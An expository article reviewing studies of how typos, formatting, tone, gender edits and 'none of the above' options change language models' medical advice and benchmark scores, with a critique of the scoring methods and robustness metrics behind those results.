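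| Edit | Extra shift | Extra wrong advice to stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Typos in 3% of characters | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Full stops changed to exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces and line breaks | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

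The margins of error on the shifts are about 2 to 5 points, so most of the ranking is uncertain, but every shift is clearly above zero. Advice about coming in or needing tests changed less, by 0.3 to 6.9 points. Part of the instability may come from the instructions, which let a model reply that it needed more information. Such a reply leaves unclear whether the patient should stay at home, so a small change in wording could change the recorded answer in either direction.

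Gourabathina and colleagues also report that overall accuracy did not change. If so, the answers that improved roughly offset those that got worse, as can happen with edited Wikipedia paragraphs, but better advice for some patients would not help those who newly received bad advice.

In a separate test, the models had to diagnose 1,333 exam-style cases. The edits lowered accuracy by an average of 7.5% when the models read the written case and 7.6% when they questioned a simulated patient. The paper concludes that conversation amplifies the problem, but the two figures are nearly the same.

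### Hesitation and alarm as evidence

Clinicians had provided answers for 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts. The study used the same answers for the edited versions, which is fair only if the edits did not change the medical evidence.

That is doubtful for the uncertain version. A patient who says she may have a rash gives weaker evidence of a rash than one who says she has it, and a doctor might reasonably ask for a photograph before deciding. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a newer comparison of models' triage advice with that of physicians, limits the edit to one or two hedging words per sentence and tells the editing model to keep the core question intact. But it still tells the model to make the patient sound "slightly uncertain about their symptoms", and that uncertainty is part of what a patient reports.

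Changes in advice caused by colourful language are harder to justify. If "Oh god" has any medical meaning, it suggests the symptom is severe or frightening, which would be a reason for more care. Yet this edit produced the largest increase in changes towards staying at home, 6.5 points. Even a doctor who discounted the alarm as the patient's usual manner would only have reason to leave the advice unchanged.

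Changing the letter case shifted the advice by 5 to 6 points. This is the best evidence of brittleness, because letter case has no plausible bearing on how serious a symptom is. Even if the models were right to respond to tone, that would explain only the additional shift of about 4 points for uncertain language and 7 for colourful language.

### Women and men

Under most edits, advice on whether to come in changed more often for women than for men, and models more often wrongly told women not to come. Advice on whether to manage at home varied more for men, but models more often wrongly told women to do so. The largest gap the paper highlights appeared when extra spaces were inserted, with models making about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients.

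The women and men in these datasets had different illnesses, so some of the gap may reflect which cases were borderline. Swapping the gender within a message keeps the illness the same. That edit changed the advice on managing at home by 7.8 points, about as much as typos did. The models were sensitive to gender, but perhaps no more than to other changes in the text.

A patient's sex can properly affect a diagnosis even when ovarian and prostate cancer are excluded, because many other diseases affect both sexes unequally. Lupus, for example, is far more common in women.

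The researchers also removed the gender markers and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. They found similar gaps between the patients a model guessed were women and those it guessed were men. But the most accurate model was right only 55% of the time, so these groups are weak evidence about actual women and men. The groups also seem to differ in how ill the patients were. Among the cancer cases, GPT-4 recommended urgent action for none of the patients it guessed were female.

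### Medical students given the same edits

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would also change their advice. They asked 36 medical students yes-or-no questions about 800 original and edited cases. Three students read each case, and none saw two versions of the same one. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-4, the two Llama 3 models and a larger Palmyra-Med, and concluded that edits to gender and tone affected the models more than the students.

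Their measure of stability was mutual information, which expresses how well the answers before an edit predict the answers after it:

MI = Σ P(a, b) × log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Here a is the answer to the original, b is the answer to the edited version, and the sum runs over the four combinations of yes and no. A higher value is supposed to mean more stable decisions.

Mutual information is a poor measure for these models because they rarely advised patients to manage at home. Suppose a student recommends home care in 40 of 100 cases before an edit and 40 after it, with 30 cases in both sets. The student has changed 20 answers, and the mutual information, using natural logarithms, is 0.18. If a model instead recommends home care in the same 2 cases both times, it has changed no answers, but its mutual information is only 0.10 because its answers vary so little from case to case.

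The students' higher values therefore don't show that their answers were steadier. The design also works against the students, because different people read the different versions, so their ordinary disagreements look like effects of the edit. Those disagreements were considerable, with agreement among the students between 0.2 and 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models agreed with one another slightly more. A fairer comparison would count how often each group's answers changed after the edit and compare that with how often they change on an unedited case.

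The researchers did count changed answers for another kind of edit, in which GPT-4 turned written cases into conversations or summaries. After these edits, the students changed their advice about 20 points more than the models did. The summaries may have left out symptoms, in which case the students were right to change their advice.

### Exam questions without the right option

Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often test models on medical exam questions and then use them for different tasks, such as judging how severe a case is. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, questioned whether high scores reflect reasoning even on the exams. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of multiple-choice medical questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". In one question, the option they replaced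 was "Reassurance", the correct response to the patient.

A clinician checked every edited question and confirmed that "None of the other answers" was now right for 68 of them. Six models answered the original and edited versions of those 68 questions, reasoning step by step.

| Model | Right, original | Right, edited | Questions lost | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 6 | 10% |
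| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 11 | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 42 | 18 | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63 | 40 | 23 | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58 | 33 | 25 | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 26 | 47% |

The names of the three models in the middle follow the article's text, but they are uncertain because its table disagrees. In the table, Claude lost 18 questions, Gemini 23 and GPT-4o 25. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers*, like the text, gives 18 for ChatGPT, but it wrongly reports the losses as total wrong answers. For example, DeepSeek-R1 got 11 of the edited questions wrong, not six.

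Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should score the same on both versions, because the clinical reasoning hasn't changed. They interpret the drop in scores as a sign that models rely on familiar patterns of answers. Scores fell least for the two models trained to reason at length, which fits that view.

### Why rejecting every option is harder

However, the edit changes the task. The original question only requires a model to rank the right option above the others, while the edited one requires it to reject each of the others as wrong. Suppose a question has four options, and a model would reject any wrong one with a probability of 0.9, independently of the rest. It would reject all three with a probability of 0.9³, or 73%. If the same model picked the right option 95% of the time when it was present, the edit would lower its score by 22 points with no change in its medical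 knowledge.

Medical questions often ask for the most appropriate next step, so when the best option is removed, the second best may still be reasonable. This may be why the clinician did not confirm 32 of the 100 edits. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) give a biological example in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*. A question asks what to call an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind, and the correct answer is "a fetus". With that option removed, "an embryo" is close enough to be tempting.

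People also find questions harder when "none of the above" is the right answer. Tam and colleagues cite an earlier study in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% on such questions, a relative drop of 32%. That is within the range of the six models' losses on MedQA and more than three times DeepSeek-R1's. The comparison is rough because the students answered different questions, but it is enough to rule out treating the models' whole drop as a defect unique to language models. Bedi and colleagues did not test people.

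Besides being harder, the edited questions have a correct answer that models tend to avoid. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025), which introduced the edit that Bedi and colleagues used, points out that exams often include a "none of the others" option but seldom make it the right one. A model that has learned this pattern will avoid the option. On MMLU, a collection of questions from 57 subjects, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 66% to 9% after the edit. Difficulty alone would only push accuracy down towards the 25% that guessing would give.

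In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) tested the habit by giving twelve open models with up to 14 billion parameters general multiple-choice questions in which "None of These" replaced either the right option or a wrong one. The table shows results for two of the models on MMLU and on MUSR, a test of reasoning about short stories.

| Share of questions right | Original | "None" replaces a wrong option | "None" replaces the right option |
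|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, MMLU | 76.9% | 78.2% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MMLU | 68.0% | 71.1% | 14.8% |
| Phi-4, MUSR | 50.1% | 56.0% | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MUSR | 40.1% | 19.2% | 66.3% |

On MMLU, Llama avoided the option "None of These" whether or not it was right. On MUSR it favoured that option, so its score rose when "None of These" was right and halved when it was wrong. Eight of the twelve models improved on MUSR when the edit removed the right answer. Kodavali and Singh attribute this to a bias towards the phrase when there are only two or three options, and better reading of the stories can't explain it.

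Some of the losses on MMLU must also come from unsuitable questions. Tam and colleagues had GPT-4o judge which MMLU questions could properly take "none of the above" as an answer. It accepted an average of 73% in science and technical subjects but only 50% in the social sciences. Kodavali and Singh describe no such check. But even if a third of their edited questions still had a defensible answer among the options, that would not fully explain Phi-4's loss of 43 points.

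Training can change the habit quickly. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions with a "none" option, using pairs of right and wrong answers. Its score on questions where "none" was right rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its score on ordinary questions stayed at about 63%. The training hadn't improved its knowledge of the subjects, so much of the original failure came from a bias against choosing "none". The trained model also chose "none" too often, since its score on questions where "none" was wrong fell from 64.1% to 54.7%. The gain was about three times the loss, so the training did more than replace one bias with another.

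*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) suggests that a model ranks the options and picks the one that seems least wrong. Such a model would do well on ordinary exams and badly when it should reject every option. Doctors sometimes have to reject every diagnosis they first suspected, so this weakness could matter in practice. But the exam edit exaggerates the weakness if a model knows the right diagnosis and only avoids an option because its wording is unusual.

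Other edits to exam questions also need a medical check. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) describes a MedQA question about a lupus patient with a blood clot. When a rewording changed the names of diagnostic tests, a Llama and a Mistral model switched from the right answer to a wrong one, while a Qwen and a GPT model did not. According to the paper, the new names made it harder to match the question with its options. Someone without medical training could easily mistake two such names for synonyms.

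### Results from 2026

Neither of the two main experiments used current models. Bedi and colleagues ran theirs in March and April 2025, and the other used GPT-4 and Llama 3, which are older still. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) covers GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it tests whether they resist false statements placed around medical questions, which is a different ability from giving the same advice when a message is in lower case.

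*Green Shielding* (2026) avoids the "none" option by hiding all the answer options. This lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, by 22.2% on MedQA and by 3.9% on MedXpertQA, a harder test. Answering without options is also harder, so the drop doesn't measure fragility alone. It is still the more useful figure for anyone planning to use such a model with patients, because patients describe their symptoms without listing possible diagnoses.

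## Typos, formatting and rewording in tests of recent models

Rewording a text may slightly change the evidence it gives, but changing only its layout should not affect a model's answer. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only details such as capital letters and the separator between a label like "Passage" and the text after it. With ten layouts for each of 53 tasks, the median gap between a model's best and worst layout was 7.5 accuracy points, and the largest, for Llama 2 13B, was 76. Changing the layout sometimes reversed which of two models scored higher.

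Researchers at Meta and two universities built *Brittlebench* to test whether newer models still have this weakness. It was released in March 2026 and revised in October, and it applies fifteen edits in four families, all meant to preserve the meaning.

| Family | Edits |
|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, deleted common words, split words, merged words, spaces around punctuation, runs of spaces |
| Padding | Five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the text |
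| Augmentation | A persona for the model, an emotional phrase, an explanatory rewording |
| Paraphrase | New vocabulary, new sentence structure, or free rewording, all written by GPT-4o |

The researchers applied these edits to eight existing tests. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA. The other two are GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and HumanEval, a set of short programs to complete. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

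Under the suite's standard, an edit is valid if the reference answer stays correct and the question keeps all the information needed to reach it. GPT-5 compared 2,400 edited questions with their originals, covering the four types of edit most likely to do damage (typos and deleted, split or merged words), and rated 99.8% as keeping the needed information. In some of the five failures, the edit damaged a phrase like "greater than" or deleted a word such as "of" from a statement about quantities.

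The human check is less reassuring. Three people labelled a smaller sample and agreed on 89% of it. If they had rejected only one edit in 500, they would have agreed almost every time, so they must have rejected many more. They and GPT-5 also saw each original beside its edited version, which makes a garbled word easy to recognise. Unlike the readers for *Adversarial GLUE*, nobody had to answer the edited questions without seeing the originals. This omission matters most for typos, because the default setting alters about half the words in a question.

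### How much accuracy the edits cost

The table shows how many points four of the models lost on average across the six multiple-choice tests, without worked examples in the prompt.

| Points lost | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4.28 | 9.32 | 7.54 | 7.49 |
| Common words deleted | 4.56 | 8.34 | 5.05 | 6.99 |
| Runs of spaces inserted | 6.49 | 4.50 | 1.47 | 5.49 |
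| Words merged | 1.92 | 3.78 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Words split | 1.90 | 3.55 | 0.51 | 2.38 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.19 | 3.68 | 0.11 | −0.05 |
| Quotation marks as padding | 1.87 | 0.77 | 4.64 | 6.65 |
| Persona added | 0.96 | 4.01 | 0.35 | 1.04 |
| Paraphrase, worst of three | 0.38 | 5.66 | 0.49 | 0.88 |

The paper's main results give only the largest loss in each family of edits. For word-level edits, that is 6.49 points for Claude Opus 4.5, from inserting one to ten spaces after about a tenth of the characters, and 9.32 points for GPT-5, from typos. Picking the worst of six results exaggerates the loss, as it did for human readers under AddSent. Averaged over all six word-level edits, the losses are 3.2 points for Claude and 5.5 for GPT-5. The comparison between the two models is also uncertain, since the 95% intervals overlap when the researchers allow for the choice of tests. They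 were 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5.

Paraphrasing the questions lowered most models' scores by about a point or less, and the two Llama 3.1 models scored slightly higher on the reworded versions. These results may not apply to rewording in general, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and language models tend to produce standard phrasing that other models handle well. A person's rewording could be more awkward.

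GPT-5 is the exception. Apart from typos and deleted words, ten different edits each lowered its score by 3.6 to 5.7 points. They include a free paraphrase, an emotional phrase and spaces around punctuation, while padding had almost no effect. It would be surprising for such different edits to have such similar effects. Some difference between the original run and the later ones could produce the same pattern, and only a second run of the original questions could rule that out. If there was such a difference, typos themselves might lower GPT-5's score by nearer 5 points than 9.

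A single edit also changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Padding with line breaks or quotation marks changed the order most, and spaces around punctuation changed it least. But some of these models started with similar scores, such as Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, which averaged 66.4 and 64.7. A small chance variation can reverse such a pair, so repeating the unedited tests would probably have changed some rankings too.

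Step-by-step reasoning only slightly reduced the effect of typos, deleted words and extra spaces on Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy. Without reasoning, these edits lowered accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21%, a loss of 2.79 points. With reasoning, accuracy fell from 93.02% to 90.64%, a loss of 2.38 points. The relative increase in mistakes was almost the same, at 35% without reasoning and 34% with it.

The models failed in a different way on HumanEval, a programming test. Word-level edits reduced Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the damage into their programs, writing "numbe r" where the code needed "number", an error that a human programmer would fix. A program with a broken name won't run even if its logic is right. However, each HumanEval question is an unfinished program, so splitting its words can also damage code that the answer depends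 on.

### The brittleness score

*Brittlebench* also reports a brittleness score, because an average can hide changes in individual answers. The score is the share of the variance in a model's correctness that comes from differences between versions of the same question. Suppose a model answers four questions in four wordings each, and gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Question | Results in the four wordings | Share right | Variance within the question |
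|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |

When every result is 0 or 1, the variance is the share right multiplied by the share wrong. The model is right in 9 of the 16 cases, so the total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375, or about 0.246. The same rule gives the variance within each question in the last column, which averages about 0.109. The remaining 0.137 is the variance between the questions' shares in the third column, and reflects the fact that some questions are harder for this model than others. So

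total variance = variance between questions + average variance within questions

0.246 = 0.137 + 0.109

brittleness score = 0.109 / 0.246 ≈ 44%

The brittleness score is the variance within questions divided by the total variance, so it can be high for a model that hardly ever changes its answers. For example, a model that always gets 99 out of 100 questions right, and gets the other one right in half of its wordings, has an accuracy of 99.5%. Its total variance is 0.995 × 0.005, or about 0.0050, and its variance within questions is 0.25/100, or 0.0025. Its score is therefore about 50%, although only one question is affected. A second model that always gets 50 questions right, always gets 30 wrong, and gets the other 20 right in half of their wordings is unreliable on twenty times as many questions. Its score is only 21%, because the questions it always gets wrong increase the total variance.

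Random guessing also produces a high score. A model that guesses at random among four options has a one-in-four chance on every question, so no question is reliably easier than another. With many wordings, almost all the variance therefore arises within questions, and the score approaches 100%.

These two extremes make the published results harder to interpret. Most of the open models had brittleness scores of roughly 50%, and the two commercial models had scores above 25%. Among the tests, MMLU and GPQA had scores above 50%. The researchers take this as a sign that many models now know the material about equally well and differ mainly in how they handle edits. That is plausible for MMLU, but GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and guessing by the smaller models could explain its score just as well.

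The calculation also counts chance changes of answer as effects of the edits, because the researchers ran each model only once per version. They acknowledge that the variance within questions is therefore an upper limit on what the edits caused. Repeated runs of the same text, like those of Gourabathina and colleagues, would separate chance changes from the effects of the edits. Harsher edits would also raise the brittleness scores, so a score means little outside the set of edits that produced it.

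### Whether the scoring creates the sensitivity

The method a test uses to mark a model's output as right or wrong can itself be sensitive to wording. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that two common scoring methods cause much of the sensitivity that earlier studies attributed to models.

In log-likelihood scoring, a program calculates the probability that the model assigns to each option and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, without having the model write an answer. One of the instructions in the study asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction gives "I" a high probability as the first word and every option letter a tiny one. If the program compares only the four letters, it might find that A is the most probable, perhaps because "A" often begins an English sentence. If the right option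 is C, the program would then mark the model wrong, even though the model would have written "I have chosen option C".

The other method is rigid matching, which compares the words in a model's written answer with those in the reference answer. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", the F1 score is only 0.5.

To avoid both problems, Hua and colleagues let the models answer freely and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference. They tested seven models on six datasets, with twelve versions of the instructions for each. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25%, which guessing would achieve, to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

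The models' rankings also became more stable. The table shows how closely the rankings of four open models agreed across versions of the instructions, where 1 means the same order every time.

| Agreement between rankings | Log-likelihood scoring | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA, elementary science | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

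The problem is careless matching, not automatic scoring itself. For competition maths, Hua and colleagues used a program that can recognise equivalent expressions, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's (0.96 for both).

These results weaken the earlier evidence on formatting. Sclar and colleagues usually compared the probabilities of the options. When they instead checked whether a reply began with the expected answer, the gaps were even larger. Hua and colleagues retested Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from the same generation, and its standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 when a judge scored the replies. Much of the 76-point gap for Llama 2 13B may therefore reflect the scoring, but that is a different model, and nobody has rescored that particular task.

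Individual answers can still change when the average is stable. Three students checked the answers to 50 questions from each dataset under all twelve versions of the instructions. On 73% of the questions, the model was either right every time or wrong every time, which Hua and colleagues see as evidence that instructions have little effect. On the other 27%, correctness changed at least once. That share was 14% on ARC-Challenge and 48% on GPQA Diamond.

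Gemma's very small standard deviation on ARC-Challenge is compatible with that 14%. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets each of 140 right half the time, at random, and always gives the same answer to the rest. The standard deviation of its total is √(140 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 6 questions, which is 0.6 percentage points. Such a steady total can reassure a company choosing between models, but a user who asks one question could still be asking one of the 140.

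### Which results the objection reaches

Models tested on *Brittlebench* write out their answers, so the argument about log-likelihood doesn't apply. But they must put the letter of their choice inside a special answer tag, and a program reads only what is in the tag. The test is therefore open to the objection to rigid matching, since a right answer outside the tag counts as wrong.

The program's failure to find answers probably explains much of the damage from padding in the weaker models. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.1% on the unedited multiple-choice tests and 10.7% with quotation marks as padding. Blind guessing would give roughly 20% to 25%. Misunderstanding the questions could hardly put a model so far below chance, so the program must have failed to find many of its answers. The largest loss in the study's main results, 21.6 points, also comes from this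 model and this edit.

The GSM8K results look unreliable for the same reason. Llama 3.3 70B scored only 53.8% on the unedited problems, and adding material such as a persona raised its score to 65.6%. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% for the same model on 100 GSM8K problems. Most of the gap must come from how the two studies prompted the model and extracted its answers. When a test fails to count that many right answers, an edit can raise or lower the score just by changing the form of the reply.

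The objection doesn't explain all of Claude's losses. The experiment with step-by-step reasoning left out questions for which the program couldn't extract an answer, and Claude's score still fell by between 2 and 3 points. The same three edits lowered its score by an average of 5.1 points in the main results. Unreadable answers may explain part of that difference, but the two averages also weight the tests differently.

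Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and the labels of the options but left the questions intact, so their work doesn't show that typos are harmless either. The two studies largely agree on rewording, since paraphrases reduced most models' performance very little in both.

### Familiar wording in the answer options

Log-likelihood scoring has another weakness when it compares the probabilities of whole answers instead of letters. A model gives familiar phrases a higher probability, so it may favour an option because of its wording. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, tested this with two small models that should have learned the same facts. They trained one on English web pages and the other on the same pages after a language model had translated them into Spanish and back.

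On ordinary English tests, the model trained on the original pages scored higher than the one trained on the translation, by 2.3 points on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, and by 4.4 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text. The translation may have garbled some facts, so the two models probably didn't learn exactly the same things. But a correction for wording removed most of the difference.

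The correction, called ParaEval, has Claude Opus 4.6 write five alternative versions of every option. Each option then gets the score of its most probable version:

score of option i = the highest value of log P(version j of option i | question)

The option with the highest score counts as the model's choice. With this method, the original model led by only 0.1 points on ARC-Easy and trailed by 1.3 on HellaSwag. The models generally preferred the plainer of two phrasings, such as "speed of movement" over "the rate of the motion".

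In another experiment, the researchers replaced only the right answers with their most probable wordings, and accuracy on ARC rose by about 8 to 14 points. Janeiro and colleagues conclude that many apparent errors are mismatches in phrasing. But some of that gain is automatic, because an option with six wordings has more chances to get a high score than options with one, whatever the model knows. ParaEval avoids this bias by rewording the wrong options too, which can lower scores. The model trained on the original pages lost about 3 points on HellaSwag, apparently because some wrong options had been easy to reject for their clumsy wording.

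ParaEval also narrowed the gap between English and Spanish versions of the tests for open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to small models. It matters most to developers who use this low-compute form of scoring to compare models during training. It doesn't affect tests in which the model writes the letter of its answer.

### Why typos may do more harm than rewording

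Typos lower most models' scores in *Brittlebench* by several points, while paraphrases hardly lower them at all. Many people would expect the reverse, because a reader hardly notices a misspelled word but has to think about a rephrased sentence. One likely reason is that a program called a tokeniser divides text into tokens from a fixed list before the language model receives it. A common word like "explains" is usually a single token. The misspelling "expkains" isn't on the list, so the tokeniser breaks it into smaller pieces that rarely occur together. A paraphrase that replaces a word with a synonym normally gives the model another familiar token.

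Zhu and colleagues tested this account by editing questions from four tests. They replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key, swapped two letters, or inserted fillers such as "um". The table shows some of the results when one word in ten had a typo.

| Accuracy | Original | Wrong key | Swapped letters | Fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, GSM8K | 84.5% | 70.6% | 56.9% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, GSM8K | 80.4% | 72.9% | 58.6% | 80.2% |
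| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 69.8% | 51.8% | 42.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, BoolQ | 87.8% | 80.3% | 81.2% | 87.0% |

Fillers, which make a question longer but leave its words intact, did almost no harm. Typos did the most harm on GSM8K, but some of those edits were invalid because the program treated numbers like any other word. A swap could turn 48 into 84 and change the right answer. When a swap fell within a number, 77% of previously right answers became wrong, compared with 33% when it didn't, so the invalid edits explain only part of the loss. *Brittlebench* avoids this problem by keeping typos out of mathematical expressions.

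The evidence that broken tokens cause the remaining losses is mixed. In a test with Llama 3.3 70B, simulated scanning errors split words into more tokens than swapped letters did. Yet the model scored at least 91% on GSM8K with the scanning errors and 79% with the swaps, compared with 95% on the original problems. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the number of tokens matters less than whether the model has often seen such tokens before. This is plausible because scanning errors are common in old digitised texts, but each score is based on only 100 problems.

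The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a follow-up with 500 GSM8K problems, swapped letters lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 69.4% to 68.2%. In the main experiment, the same edit at the same rate had lowered the model's accuracy by almost 28 points. Different problem samples and prompts can't easily explain the gap, so the exact losses in the table deserve caution.

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, tested the effect of tokens separately by giving models the same text divided in an unusual way, for example "probable" as "prob" and "able". The models usually still did the right task. Differences inside the network between the usual and unusual divisions shrank during training, except in the last layer. Some answers changed. The unusual divisions could hurt performance on easy problems, but they also led to solutions that the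 models hadn't found with the usual ones. Unfamiliar tokens therefore cause some instability, and a typo adds a second difficulty because it also removes a correct letter.

In *How Perturbations Propagate* (September 2026), Chan, Liu and colleagues traced the effects of edits through the networks of four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen models. They gave the models 300 edited Wikipedia passages and measured how much each model's continuation differed from its continuation of the original passage, on a scale from 0 to 1. With edits at a rate of 5%, the difference for the smallest GPT-2 was 0.51 for typos and 0.13 for synonyms.

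That comparison exaggerates the contrast, because the rate counts characters for typos and words for synonyms. In a text of five-letter words, typos in 5% of the characters affect 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of the words. A fairer comparison is with synonyms at a rate of 30%, which produced a difference of 0.42. Typos still had the larger effect while changing fewer words, although the program may not have found a synonym for every word it selected. The measure also counts any change in the text, not just mistakes, and GPT-2 dates from 2019.

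Inside GPT-2, typos and random characters changed the network's internal states more than synonyms or reordered words did. This is partly an artefact, because a typo usually adds tokens and moves the words after it to later positions, so a position-by-position comparison matches up different words. Chan and colleagues point this out and treat the result as descriptive.

Zhu and colleagues tried to undo the effect of misspellings inside four models by changing attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. Fragments of misspelled words attracted a large share of it. When the researchers copied the attention pattern from the correctly spelled question into a run with the misspelled one, three of the four models did significantly worse. Restoring both the attention and the original tokens recovered between 45% and 71% of the lost accuracy in three models. The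 fragments distract a model, but it also seems to use them to identify the intended word, which would explain why directing its attention elsewhere doesn't help.

Correcting the spelling beforehand often failed. A spell-checker recovered some accuracy when the typos came from hitting the wrong key, but lowered it further when letters were swapped, because it sometimes replaced a garbled word with the wrong real one. When Llama 3.1 8B corrected the text itself, its accuracy on BoolQ fell from 73% to 13% after it rewrote parts of the passages that the questions depended on.

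### Typos in newer models and other tasks

Typos also do the most damage in tests of more everyday tasks. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) covers 41 models that had to identify what a user's request was about. Removing punctuation made a negligible difference, and swapping neighbouring words lowered scores by an average of 2.2 points. Converting text to lower case had no measurable effect, although it had shifted the medical advice of older models. With typos, Qwen2.5 7B lost only 1.3 points, while the other competitive models lost between 6.9 and 26. Qwen2 7B, the most accurate model on clean text, lost almost nine times as much as its successor, Qwen2.5 7B. The experiment used one random set of typos, so the exact figures could change with another, but a good score on clean text evidently did not mean that a model would handle typos well.

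The losses were smaller in French. According to *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), heavy keyboard typos reduced the accuracy of six models by 0.9 to 4.0 points, more than any other edit tested at high intensity. Within each model family, the larger models lost less accuracy, but their estimates of how likely their answers were to be right didn't necessarily hold up better.

Few tests of this kind cover models newer than Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, with and without extended reasoning, on 100 questions from each of their four tests. One word in ten had a typo.

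| Average accuracy | Original | Wrong key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.4 without reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

On these figures, GPT-5.4 was no more robust to wrong-key typos than GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and reasoning increased its loss from 9.3 points to 14.7. That increase is about 22 answers out of 400, so it could be partly chance. The result also conflicts with two others. Claude Opus 4.5 lost slightly less when it reasoned step by step, and Golikov and colleagues found GPT-5.4 largely unaffected even by reversed words, though they had told it how the text was altered.

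*Brittlebench* put typos in about half of the words and lowered Claude's score by 4.3 points. Zhu and colleagues altered only a tenth of the words, yet GPT-5.4's score fell by more than twice as much, so the number of typos can't explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that Zhu and colleagues' typos could change the numbers in a maths problem. Reasoning can't recover a number that is no longer in the text, and if a model works carefully from the wrong number, the test will count its answer as wrong.

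## What the different robustness scores measure

Two researchers can give a model the same edited questions, mark the answers the same way, and still disagree about whether it is robust because they use different scores. An invented example with ten questions shows how far the scores can diverge. Each question has an original version and nine edits that keep its meaning. Model A gets the same eight questions right in every version and the other two wrong in every version. Model B gets all ten originals right but gets exactly one of the nine edits of each question wrong.

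### Four scores from the same answers

Suppose a test has N questions, each with an original version and K edits. Four common scores are:

average accuracy after editing = right answers to edited questions / (N × K)

relative drop = (accuracy on originals − average accuracy after editing) / accuracy on originals

flip rate = edited questions whose answer differs from the answer to the original / (N × K)

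worst-case accuracy = questions answered correctly in all K + 1 versions / N

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on originals | 80% | 100% |
| Average accuracy after editing | 80% | 89% |
| Relative drop | 0% | 11% |
| Flip rate | 0% | 11% |
| Worst-case accuracy | 80% | 0% |

A's flip rate is zero only if its wrong answers also stay the same. B has the better average, but A looks more robust on the other three scores. The brittleness score differs most, at 0% for A and 100% for B, because every question is equally hard for B and all the variation in its results comes from the wording.

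The average limits how low worst-case accuracy can be. With V versions of each question, counting the original, and an average accuracy of a across all of them, worst-case accuracy is at most a and at least

1 − V × (1 − a)

or zero if that is negative. B averages 90% over ten versions, so its lower limit is 1 − 10 × 0.1, or 0%. It reaches that limit because each of its failures affects a different question. A's failures all affect the same two questions, which puts it at the upper limit.

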